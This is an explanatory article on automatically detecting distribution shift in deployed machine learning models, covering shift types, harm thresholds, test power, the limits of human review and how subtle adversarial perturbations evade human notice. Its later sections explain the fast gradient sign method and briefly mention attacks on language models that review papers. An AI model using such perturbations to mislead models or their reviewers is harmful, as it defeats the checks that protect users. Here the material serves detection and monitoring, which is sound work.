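# Automatic detection of distribution shift in deployed machine learning models

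## What distribution shift is and what a detector has to do

Distribution shift is a difference between the statistical pattern of the data used to train or validate a machine learning model and that of the data the model receives in use. Engineers usually call it drift when the difference builds up gradually. Shift matters because a model's measured accuracy holds only for data similar to the data it was measured on. A lender's model that predicts correctly for 95% of last year's applicants may do much worse on this year's, and its output, a score for each applicant, will look the same either way. An automatic shift detector uses a fixed statistical rule to compare incoming data with a reference sample, and alerts the people responsible when the two differ too much.

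If a function in conventional software expects a number and receives a word, the compiler may reject the program, or the program may stop at run time with an error message. A trained model usually has no such check. It turns any input of the right size into an answer, so a classifier of handwritten digits will return a digit for a photograph of a shoe. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write that machine learning systems tend to "fail silently", and they set out to build systems that "fail loudly" by warning when the data change. Practitioners still find it hard to detect drift and degraded performance. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list this among the barriers to monitoring that emerged from three workshops and a literature review in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

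### The kinds of shift

Let $X$ stand for an input and $Y$ for its label, the correct answer for that input. The joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ assigns a probability to every combination of the two: how often, say, a patient arrives with a certain set of symptoms and has influenza. It splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Here $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of a label given the input, and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the probability of an input given the label. The standard names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

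In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y \mid X)$ does not (a covariate is an input variable). In *Distribution Shift and Audio Data*, a post from In-Q-Tel's labs, Berkowitz gives the example of a model that outlines buildings in satellite images. It is trained only on images from the warm months and then used on images with snow. The snowy images look unlike any in the training set, though what counts as a building has not changed.

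In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. During flu season, for example, more of a clinic's patients have influenza, but the symptoms of a typical case stay the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends as a rule of thumb assuming covariate shift when the input causes the label, and label shift when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

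*Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, so the same input now has a different correct answer. The textbook's everyday example is the American vocabulary for soft drinks, which varies so much by region that a translation system could be right in one state and wrong in another. In its extreme example, all cats count as dogs from tomorrow, and all dogs as cats. A good classifier would then be wrong about nearly everything, but $P(X)$ would be unchanged, so no detector could find the shift from the pictures without labels.

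Real shifts are rarely pure covariate shift or pure label shift. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Together, these changes break the assumptions behind both covariate shift and label shift.

The recorded data can also change when the world has not. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates the true features of a case from the features that the data pipeline records. Its running example is a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening activity falls, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will cancel. Or a join between two database tables may have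 failed, so that some users no longer match their listening events and the pipeline fills in zeros. The recorded numbers can look alike in both cases, but a failed join changes neither people's behaviour nor the cancellation rate. It can also look like concept shift, because many users with a recorded zero are in fact active, so a zero now goes with a lower chance of leaving than it did in the training data.

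### Risk, and when a shift does harm

Knowing the kind of shift does not settle whether anybody needs to act. That depends on the model's *risk*, its expected loss on a given distribution. A loss function scores each prediction against the label. The simplest one is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and with that choice the risk is just the error rate. Write $R_{\text{ref}}$ for the risk on the reference distribution and $R_{\text{dep}}$ for the risk in deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas count a shift as harmful when

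$$R_{\text{dep}} > R_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon \ge 0$ is a tolerance that the user fixes in advance. A shift that leaves the risk within the tolerance is benign, and so is one that lowers it. They also allow a relative tolerance (the risk may grow by a stated fraction) or a fixed floor, such as an accuracy of 80%. The choice has consequences for a very accurate model. If its error rate goes from 1% to 3%, it is well inside a tolerance of five percentage points, and it is making three times as many mistakes.

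A large shift can be benign under this definition, as one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulated examples shows. The data form two round clouds of points in a plane, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Class 0 has its centre at −2 on the horizontal axis and class 1 at +2, so they barely overlap. Class 1 makes up 70% of the reference data but only 30% of the data in deployment. The best classifier for the original mix places its boundary at about −0.21 and misclassifies 1.3% of class 1 and 3.7% of class 0. Weighting those rates by the mix gives an overall error rate of about 2.1% before the shift and 3.0% after it. A test could detect this shift from a few dozen cases, although the shift adds only roughly one mistake per hundred cases.

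If the centres are instead at −1 and +1, as in the paper's harmful case, the clouds overlap heavily. The same reversal of the label mix, from 70/30 to 30/70, then raises the error rate of the best classifier from about 14% to 22%, which is harmful if the tolerance is five points. A shift in the other direction, which makes the class on which the model errs more often rarer, lowers the error rate.

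Benign shifts occur in real data as well as in simulations. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of a hundred objects from one half of a full rotation, then gave it photographs from the other half. Their tests detected the difference, but accuracy did not suffer. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, examined four datasets on subjects such as hospital readmission and credit default. Five standard shift detectors separated the old data from the new with a score of at least 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The loss of accuracy stayed below the study's harm threshold of about 4.8 percentage points in all four datasets. Accuracy depends only on how much of the data falls where the model errs, so any amount of data can shift among the cases the model gets right without reducing accuracy.

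Small changes can harm a model for the same reason. Leest and colleagues note that a failed join may blank out a whole group of columns with little effect, while a short delay in refreshing another feature may substantially degrade the model.

Distribution shift is hard to handle because the labels for a deployed model's predictions, which would make it easy, are usually missing or late. A bank, for example, learns about a loan default months after the lending decision. Engineers therefore track the inputs as a stand-in for the risk, even though Leest and colleagues describe such measures as weakly correlated with actual performance loss.

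### The double requirement

According to Berkowitz, a useful detector must be sensitive to harmful changes in the data but "not be triggered by the usual fluctuations". These fluctuations include both chance differences, since two samples from an unchanged source never match exactly, and real but harmless changes, such as the difference between weekday and weekend traffic. Berkowitz suggests well-calibrated statistical tests as one approach. These tests control alarms caused by chance, but they don't prevent alarms caused by harmless changes. A good test will detect the change in traffic every Saturday unless the reference data include weekends or the detector measures something closer to harm.

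A *hypothesis test* starts from a null hypothesis, usually that nothing has changed, and computes a single number, the test statistic, from the data. The *p-value* is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The tester chooses a *significance level* beforehand, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. In a *two-sample test*, the null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same distribution, so it is the natural tool for comparing reference data with deployment data.

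A p-value is not the probability that no shift has occurred, and a tiny one does not imply a large or damaging shift. Rabanser and colleagues found an example in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with a supposedly random split into training and test images. When they compared the sixes in the two parts, they got a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below their threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which was strict because they were running many tests at once. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, a real difference that their check for harm classed as harmless.

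Three quantities describe how well a detector works. Its *false-alarm rate* is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift that it should report. Its *power* is the probability of an alarm when there is a shift of a given size. Its *detection delay* is the time, or the number of observations, between the start of the shift and the alarm.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the null hypothesis. In a two-sample test, the null hypothesis is that the distribution has not changed, so an alarm on a benign shift is correct. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use the null hypothesis that the deployment risk is still within the tolerance, which makes the same alarm an error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) sets up the problem similarly. It measures harm as the increase in risk over the original distribution, and the goal is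 to limit false alarms and shorten the average time to a correct one.

### Why sensitivity and quiet conflict

With a fixed amount of data and the same statistic, a detector can gain power only by giving more false alarms. *Detecting shifts in your data*, another post from In-Q-Tel's labs, by Mejia and Gornet, describes a detector that scores how far the mix of a model's predictions has moved from the expected mix. Its alarm threshold trades false positives against false negatives. One of the post's illustrations is a classifier that normally answers "dog" for half of its pictures and "cat" for the other half. Suppose the share of "dog" answers rises to 60%, and the detector raises an alarm when the share in a batch is too far from 50%. The binomial distribution, which describes repeated coin tosses, gives the following figures.

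| Alarm when the share differs from 50% by | Pictures in the batch | False-alarm rate | Power against a rise to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10 points | 100 | 3.5% | 46% |
| more than 5 points | 100 | 27% | 82% |
| more than 5 points | 400 | 4% | 98% |

With a hundred pictures and the cautious threshold, the detector misses the shift more than half the time. Halving the threshold lets it catch the shift more often than not, but also causes false alarms in more than a quarter of unchanged batches. No threshold can fully separate the two cases, because unchanged and shifted sources both often produce the same count, such as 56 dogs in a hundred pictures.

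More data lets a detector combine a low false-alarm rate with high power. Four hundred pictures halve the chance variation, which is enough to achieve both. Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of sample size on image data, using a range of simulated shifts and a significance level of 0.05. Their best method detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. It detected more than half of the large shifts from only 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do the same for small ones.

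But a larger sample delays detection. A batch of 400 takes four times as long to fill as a batch of 100, and the model may be giving wrong answers in the meantime. Although more data reduce the effect of chance, they also make the detector more likely to react to harmless change, because a larger sample raises the power of a two-sample test against every difference, including benign ones. With enough data, a test will flag something like the slant of the MNIST sixes.

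A detector can also catch more shifts by using a better statistic. With 50 images per test, Rabanser and colleagues detected 26% of the shifts when they compared raw pixels one by one, and 47% when they compared the probabilities that a trained classifier assigned to its classes, using the same images and significance level. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that detection rates in overhead imagery generally rose with the number of images in each window, and that one test reached consistently high rates even in the smallest windows, where others needed more images. However, the ranking was not stable, and the same detector behaved differently across models and shifts.

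A more powerful statistic still reacts to benign shifts. To ignore them, a detector needs a statistic that tracks the model's risk, so that a shift among cases the model gets right doesn't set off an alarm.

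## Why human inspection fails at scale

People still do much of the checking of deployed AI systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in 26 fields, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. This can work while a system is small, because someone who reads every input and knows the right answers will notice most faults. As the system grows, people soon can't read all the data, and any sample they can read is too small to reveal a modest change. They also miss faults in the data they do read, at rates that psychologists have been measuring since the 1940s.

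### Too much data to read

The ride-hailing company Uber once took 45 days to notice that part of an important dataset was missing. Its fare models learn from how riders react to each component of a fare, such as surge pricing or tolls. Uber's *D3* (2023), an engineering post that introduces the company's automatic drift detector, reports that an experiment in the app changed how fares were logged, which removed one component from 10% of sessions in key US cities. Nothing crashed, and the other sessions still had the component. One of Uber's data scientists eventually came across the gap.

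Uber's fares team estimates the cost of such faults by feeding corrupted data from real incidents into a simulation and measuring the effect on the model. Corrupting the fare component in 30% of sessions reduced incremental gross bookings by 0.23%. Uber estimates that an incident like the real one, with 10% of sessions affected for 45 days, would cost millions of dollars in revenue. Managers also used the share of sessions with a given fare component to judge the health of the market.

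Uber sorted its 2022 data incidents into complete and partial losses of data. Complete losses usually came from a failed pipeline or an outage. Partial losses took five times as long to detect on average. That makes sense, because an empty table breaks every report that depends on it, while reports still look normal when a tenth of one column is missing.

Company-wide averages make partial losses even harder to see. According to Uber, data faults generally start in one city or one new version of the app, and may not show in the overall figures. Suppose a city accounts for 2% of sessions and a fare component goes missing in half of them. The share of missing values across the company rises by one percentage point, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation.

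To inspect Uber's data by hand, someone would have to look at every column for every city. Uber has more than 1,000 datasets in its most important tier, with an average of over 50 columns each. At one minute per column, a single pass would take 104 eight-hour days, before any breakdown by city. Uber's engineers estimated that writing the checks by hand would take thousands of person-weeks, and the fixed thresholds would have needed constant adjustment as the data changed.

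Hospital data pose the same problem. Wilson (2020), in *Building A Clinical Data Drift Monitoring System*, describes a Microsoft project with Philips on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from many measurements taken at many hospitals. Wilson considers it impractical to inspect all these measurements by hand, even when the team knows the model has got worse and is looking for the reason.

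### What a daily sample can show

The obvious response is to check a random sample. Suppose a reviewer compares 200 of a model's predictions with the right answers every day. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer should find about 10 errors. If a shift raises the error rate to 7%, the model makes 40% more mistakes, and the expected count rises to 14.

But the daily count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1$. Under the binomial distribution, 13% of days have 14 or more errors even when nothing has changed. After the shift, one day in six still has 10 errors or fewer. To keep false alarms below 5% of days, a reviewer has to wait for at least 16 errors in a day, and only a third of days have that many at the new error rate.

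A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed to tell an error rate $p_0$ from a higher one $p_1$:

$$n \approx \left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $z_{\alpha}$ sets the false-alarm rate and $z_{\beta}$ sets the power. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, these values are 1.645 and 0.842. With $p_0 = 0.05$ and $p_1 = 0.07$, $n$ is about 820, or four days of the reviewer's work. Detecting a smaller rise, from 5% to 6%, takes about 3,100 cases.

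Reviewers need to check 820 cases for each segment they monitor. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7% in just one of 20 equally large cities, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, and a company-wide sample of that size will almost certainly miss the change. Monitoring each city separately takes 16,400 cases, or 82 days of work for one reviewer at 200 cases a day.

A daily sample is enough to catch large failures. If the error rate tripled to 15%, the reviewer would find about 30 errors on the first day and would almost certainly notice the change. Automatic detectors that depend on labels are limited by sample size in the same way, since a labelled case carries the same information whether a person or a program checks it. Their advantage is that they can also compare unlabelled inputs and predictions, including millions at a time.

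### How much reviewers miss

The calculation assumes that the reviewer judges every case correctly. Three lines of psychological research give reasons to doubt that.

The oldest evidence concerns people watching for rare events. In the Second World War, British aircrews searching for submarines missed more and more radar signals the longer they watched, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test he devised. A pointer moved around a blank dial, one step a second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about 1% of the pointer's movements. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

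*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The break fully restored performance, and a telephone call after an hour encouraging participants to try harder restored it temporarily. The call may have helped more by interrupting the task than by encouraging participants. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with interruptions or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to pay attention. Reviewers of deployment data tend to lack such feedback, because nobody points out a missed fault until much later, if at all.

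Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may become stricter about what they report. According to Klein and Feltmate, reviews in the 1970s mostly found stricter reporting, but a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found a real loss of discrimination in most of them, a result that later researchers have questioned. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) cite recent experiments in which stricter reporting and lapses of attention were the reliable predictors. Either way, observers report a smaller share of the faults that occur. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7% just as its reviewer begins to miss two errors in seven, the recorded rate will stay at 5%.

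People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time per image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first laboratory measurement of this effect, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer. The miss rate was much higher in the everyday setting, where it reached 30% according to *Individual differences predict low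 prevalence visual search performance*.

The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, and it also produced more false alarms. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a new explanation, that people disengage from the task more often when targets are rare and miss the target when they do.

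When a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, a reviewer who misses 30% of the errors sees a rise from 3.5% to 4.9%. By the formula above, detecting the rise then takes about 1,200 cases, compared with 820 for a reviewer who misses none.

Reviewing a model's output is also difficult because the model has already suggested an answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

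| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Having reviewers label each case before they see the model's answer can guard against this, though it usually takes longer than approving or rejecting that answer.

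### How far the experiments transfer

The exact percentages are not reliable estimates for model monitoring, because the AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment was simulated and was wrong far more often than a good deployed model would be. More generally, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for relying mostly on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

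Reading through a queue of predictions is close to screening, so research on rare targets is a better guide than vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on. Model errors are often too frequent to fall within the 1% condition, but *Individual differences* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets even when those targets appear in up to 10% of images.

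Mackworth's experiment is closer to watching a live dashboard, but dashboards show many things at once, and research on complex displays has given contradictory results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes one experiment in which watching three displays made the decline start from the first signal. In others, people watching 6 to 36 sources missed signals but showed little or no decline over several hours.

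Recent experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are more relevant here. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an agent on programming tasks. Its work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes defective without visibly failing. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Many participants ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect.

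Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that people also missed small but important errors in the step-by-step records that agents produce. Their redesigned display helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. The general finding that people overlook subtle faults without realising it therefore seems to hold for AI output, although nobody has measured how often reviewers miss drift.

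### Why looks mislead about harm

Even a tireless reviewer who looked only at the inputs would have to guess which changes matter to the model. The slanted sixes in MNIST were a clear statistical difference that did no harm, and they are also nearly invisible. Rabanser and colleagues write that the shift "does not look particularly significant to the human eye". They were not looking for it when their tests indicated that the training and test images differed. They then looked at the images ranked most distinctive by a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. Many were sixes, and comparing the average six in each set revealed the slant.

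A shift can also look mild to a person and still harm the model, which is more dangerous than a harmless shift that looks severe. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) alters the MNIST test images in 15 ways that leave the digits readable. One alteration draws a zigzag line across the digit, another blurs it, and a third, called translation, moves it within the frame. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested whether each of these three raised the error rate of a network trained on clean digits by more than ten percentage points. Only translation was consistently harmful, though it is arguably the mildest of the three to the eye. They got the same result for translation with five separately trained networks.

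Mu and Gilmer's measurements show how large the gap is. The second network in the table below was trained to withstand adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input computed to make a model err.

| Change to the image | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Accuracy of a network trained against adversarial perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% |
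| Zigzag line | 91.8% | 70.1% |
| Brightening | 97.3% | 44.6% |
| Translation | 56.3% | 53.8% |

Brightening MNIST images barely affects the ordinary network, but it makes the network that resists tiny changes wrong more than half the time. Mu and Gilmer explain that this kind of network gets its resistance by in effect rounding each pixel to black or white, since most MNIST pixels are already close to one or the other. That is probably why brightening causes errors. When they trained the ordinary network further on translated digits, its accuracy on them rose from 56.3% to 99.1%. How much a change reduces accuracy therefore depends on what the model has learned, which a person can't determine by looking at the image.

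Mu and Gilmer found that most of the images the ordinary network got wrong were easy for a person to classify, so someone checking the answers would have caught most of these mistakes. But checking each answer takes a person's time, which again limits the sample size.

### What people do better

A person found Uber's missing fare component, which no automatic check had caught. A monitor measures only what someone chose to measure, but a data scientist working on something else can notice that a number makes no sense. Uber reviewed its 2022 incidents and concluded that tests for drift in individual columns could have caught almost half of them. That is a strong case for such tests, but the rest needed another kind of check.

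People are also better at working out what a change means. Wilson gives the example of an intensive care unit whose recalibrated blood pressure monitors start to read diastolic pressure 25 points too high. A statistical test can show that the readings have changed, but not whether the patients are sicker or the equipment is different. A call to the ward would settle that. Wilson notes that some drift is seasonal or expected, and wants data scientists to discuss the rest with hospital staff before the model's next performance reports go out.

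Human inspection is most useful after a detector raises an alarm. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 batches of data are faulty, and a detector catches 80% of the faulty batches but also flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 8 faulty batches and about 50 sound ones. A reviewer can then examine 58 batches instead of 1,000, and about one in seven will be faulty instead of one in a hundred. Faults are therefore no longer as rare among the batches under review as the targets people missed most often in the experiments. People also need to label fewer cases at this point. Rabanser and colleagues could estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data by labelling only the most unusual cases, between 0.1% and 1% of the whole sample.

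Having people investigate a detector's alerts depends on keeping false alarms down. Analysts who defend computer networks already work this way, and *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes their job as tedious and monotonous because most of the alerts they investigate are false. If a detector raises too many false alarms, its users must again search for rare targets, now among the alerts.

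*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two errors that people make when they trust automation too much: they follow wrong advice, or they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A team with a drift detector could make the second error by treating the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. It is therefore worth having someone keep reading a small random sample, since even 200 cases a day will expose a large failure that the detector was not built to measure.

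## Why people cannot see adversarial perturbations, and what a test can see

Someone who checks a random sample of a model's inputs may not notice that some are adversarially perturbed. Berkowitz gives adversarial attacks as an example of shifts that are not obvious to people. That is true of the smallest perturbations that defeat an undefended image classifier, though people often notice somewhat larger ones. A statistical test can detect perturbations that people miss, but only if enough of the inputs in a batch contain them.

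### How a tiny change can reverse an answer

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early and influential explanation that starts from a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative, and an attacker may change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$. (Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of a change to the input, not the tolerance on risk.) To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and adds $\varepsilon$ wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, by a total of

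$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average absolute weight. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the change at any one point is the same however many inputs there are. But for a given average weight, the effect on the score grows in proportion to $n$.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 input values. With an average weight of 0.001 and an $\varepsilon$ of 8/255 (8 brightness levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file), the score moves by about 4.7. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 2.35 means a 91% chance of a cat. Subtracting 4.7 gives −2.35, or a 9% chance. With the same average weight and $\varepsilon$, the score of a 28 × 28 greyscale digit would move by only 0.025.

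Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because about half of its changes raise the score and the other half lower it. If the noise adds or subtracts $\varepsilon$ at random and all the weights are equally large, the score typically moves by $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.012, which is nearly 400 times less than the adversarial change. A model can therefore classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail on an adversarial perturbation that is no larger at any pixel. Networks that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on digits with random noise still misclassified at least 86% of adversarial digits, while training on adversarial digits cut the error rate from 89% to 18%.

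Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same approach to work. They replaced the weights with the gradient, which measures how much the model's loss changes when each pixel changes slightly. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In their best-known example, changing each pixel by about the smallest brightness step in an image file made a network label a panda as a gibbon.

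Later measurements suggest that real networks fail in a more complicated way than the linear argument describes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are significantly less linear along the line from an image to its adversarial version than in random directions. The linear argument still shows how tiny changes can add up to a large one.

### What people notice

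*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested whether 330 people recruited online could spot perturbations in 50 bird photographs. Each photograph appeared once unaltered and once each with changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels. Although participants had seen examples and were looking for perturbations, they mostly missed them at 1 and 2 levels. They identified most of the altered images at 4 levels and over 80% at 8. Changes of up to 1 level were enough to reduce an undefended network's accuracy in naming the species from 74% to 0.15%.

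Researchers typically test a model's robustness at 8 levels, so the perturbations in standard tests are not necessarily invisible. Visibility also depends on the pattern of the change. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew that some images were perturbed identified only 27% of the altered ones at 8 levels and 42% at 16. In a second test, ten people picked the 20 most altered-looking images from a set of 40. Each image had been changed by up to 16 levels using one of four attack methods. Random picking would select half of each method's images on average, but participants selected 84% of the images from the most visible method and only about 30% from each of the two least visible.

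Perturbations that fool a more robust model may also change what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that 8-level perturbations that fooled such a model quite often affected people in the same way. Both the model and most people mistook one altered picture of a house for a road.

### Effects on human choices

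Perturbations can influence people who would dismiss them as noise. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They added a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye to each of ten image networks, then computed each perturbation against all ten at once. Participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of random patterns, and pressed a button for one of two answers, such as cat or dog. The researchers made the changes large enough to notice on the screen, up to 32 levels, to have a good chance of producing an effect.

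For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped perturbations were just as strong but no longer matched the image, and they changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. In an experiment with the same design and number of participants, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

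Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both answer choices were wrong. For example, they might perturb an image of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. Participants chose the target of the perturbation more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise. But with unlimited time, people generally still saw the original object.

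Veerabadran and colleagues then ran three experiments with no time limit and changes of only 2 to 16 levels, each with almost 400 people. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, the researchers perturbed one version of an omelette photograph, for example, towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some rounds they asked which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or cleaner version could not explain different answers to the two questions.

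In this experiment, participants' choices agreed with the perturbation 52% of the time when its size was 2 levels, where guessing would give 50%. A network that was not used to compute the perturbations agreed with them 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, participants were 5 to 7 percentage points above chance.

Small perturbations therefore do affect people, but far too weakly to make people useful as detectors. By the sample-size formula for a reviewer's error counts, distinguishing 52% from 50% with 80% power takes about 3,900 choices. A reviewer of deployment data also has no second version for comparison and doesn't know which question to ask. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single altered images, the participants made relatively few errors even at 16 levels, so a reviewer would see an ordinary cat in an image that the network misclassified.

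The difference may arise because networks rely on features that predict the label without causing it, an explanation Veerabadran and colleagues attribute to Ilyas and colleagues. People may be much less sensitive to those features, though the small bias in the experiments suggests that they are not completely insensitive.

Psychologists also disagree about how often people and machines interpret more conspicuous adversarial images, such as patterns resembling television static, in the same way. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often anticipate the machine's label. Dujmović and colleagues found in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and answers. This dispute is about how similar human and machine vision are, and has little bearing on whether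 a reviewer would notice a subtle perturbation in an ordinary photograph.

### Sound and text

Perturbations of sound can be just as hard to notice. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), 15 audio and multimedia researchers used high-quality equipment to try to tell original recordings from attacked ones. Across 12 pairs of five-second clips, their average accuracy was not significantly above chance. Individual accuracy varied widely, though, and a less cautious statistical test might have found a difference. The attacked recordings were still reasonably intelligible, but the noise-removal model turned them into unintelligible speech.

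*TransferBreaker* (2026) attacked speech recognition with noise that had about 1/500 of the energy of the speech. An automatic measure of intelligibility gave 0.97 out of 1 on about four hours of Polish recordings. A measure of sound quality gave only 3.0 out of a maximum of 4.5, mainly because of quiet background noise between words. A listener might hear a faint hiss in the pauses but could easily attribute it to a cheap microphone.

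Attackers can also add ordinary speech to a recording, but this works best when people can hear it. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), 16 listeners failed to notice very quiet added speech in 77.3% of ratings. At that volume, the attack succeeded against one model 21.9% of the time, only slightly more than the 18.3% with the speech muted. When the speech was loud enough for every listener to notice, the success rate reached 54.7%.

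Readers can see every changed character in a text, so attackers rely on changes that look normal. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) studied attacks on language models that review scientific papers. It found that readers had difficulty spotting words replaced by synonyms even when they knew the text contained an attack, a warning that a reviewer of deployment data would not have.

### What a batch test can detect

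A perturbation changes each pixel very little, but it must change the model's scores a lot to reverse the model's answer. A test is therefore more likely to detect it in those scores than in the raw pixels. Rabanser and colleagues applied the fast gradient sign method to MNIST digits and to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the test images and repeated each combination on five random splits of the data, so each figure below covers 30 runs.

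| Images in the sample | Test on the classifier's output scores | Kernel test on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 3% |
| 50 | 40% | 27% |
| 200 | 53% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 90% | not run |

The output scores are the probabilities that the classifier assigns to its classes. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, and the kernel test compares all of those numbers together instead of one at a time. With only 30 runs, chance can move a figure of 40% by about nine points either way, but the gap at 1,000 images is far larger than that. The attacks were clearly easier to detect from the classifier's output scores, though the test on those scores still missed most of them in samples of 50.

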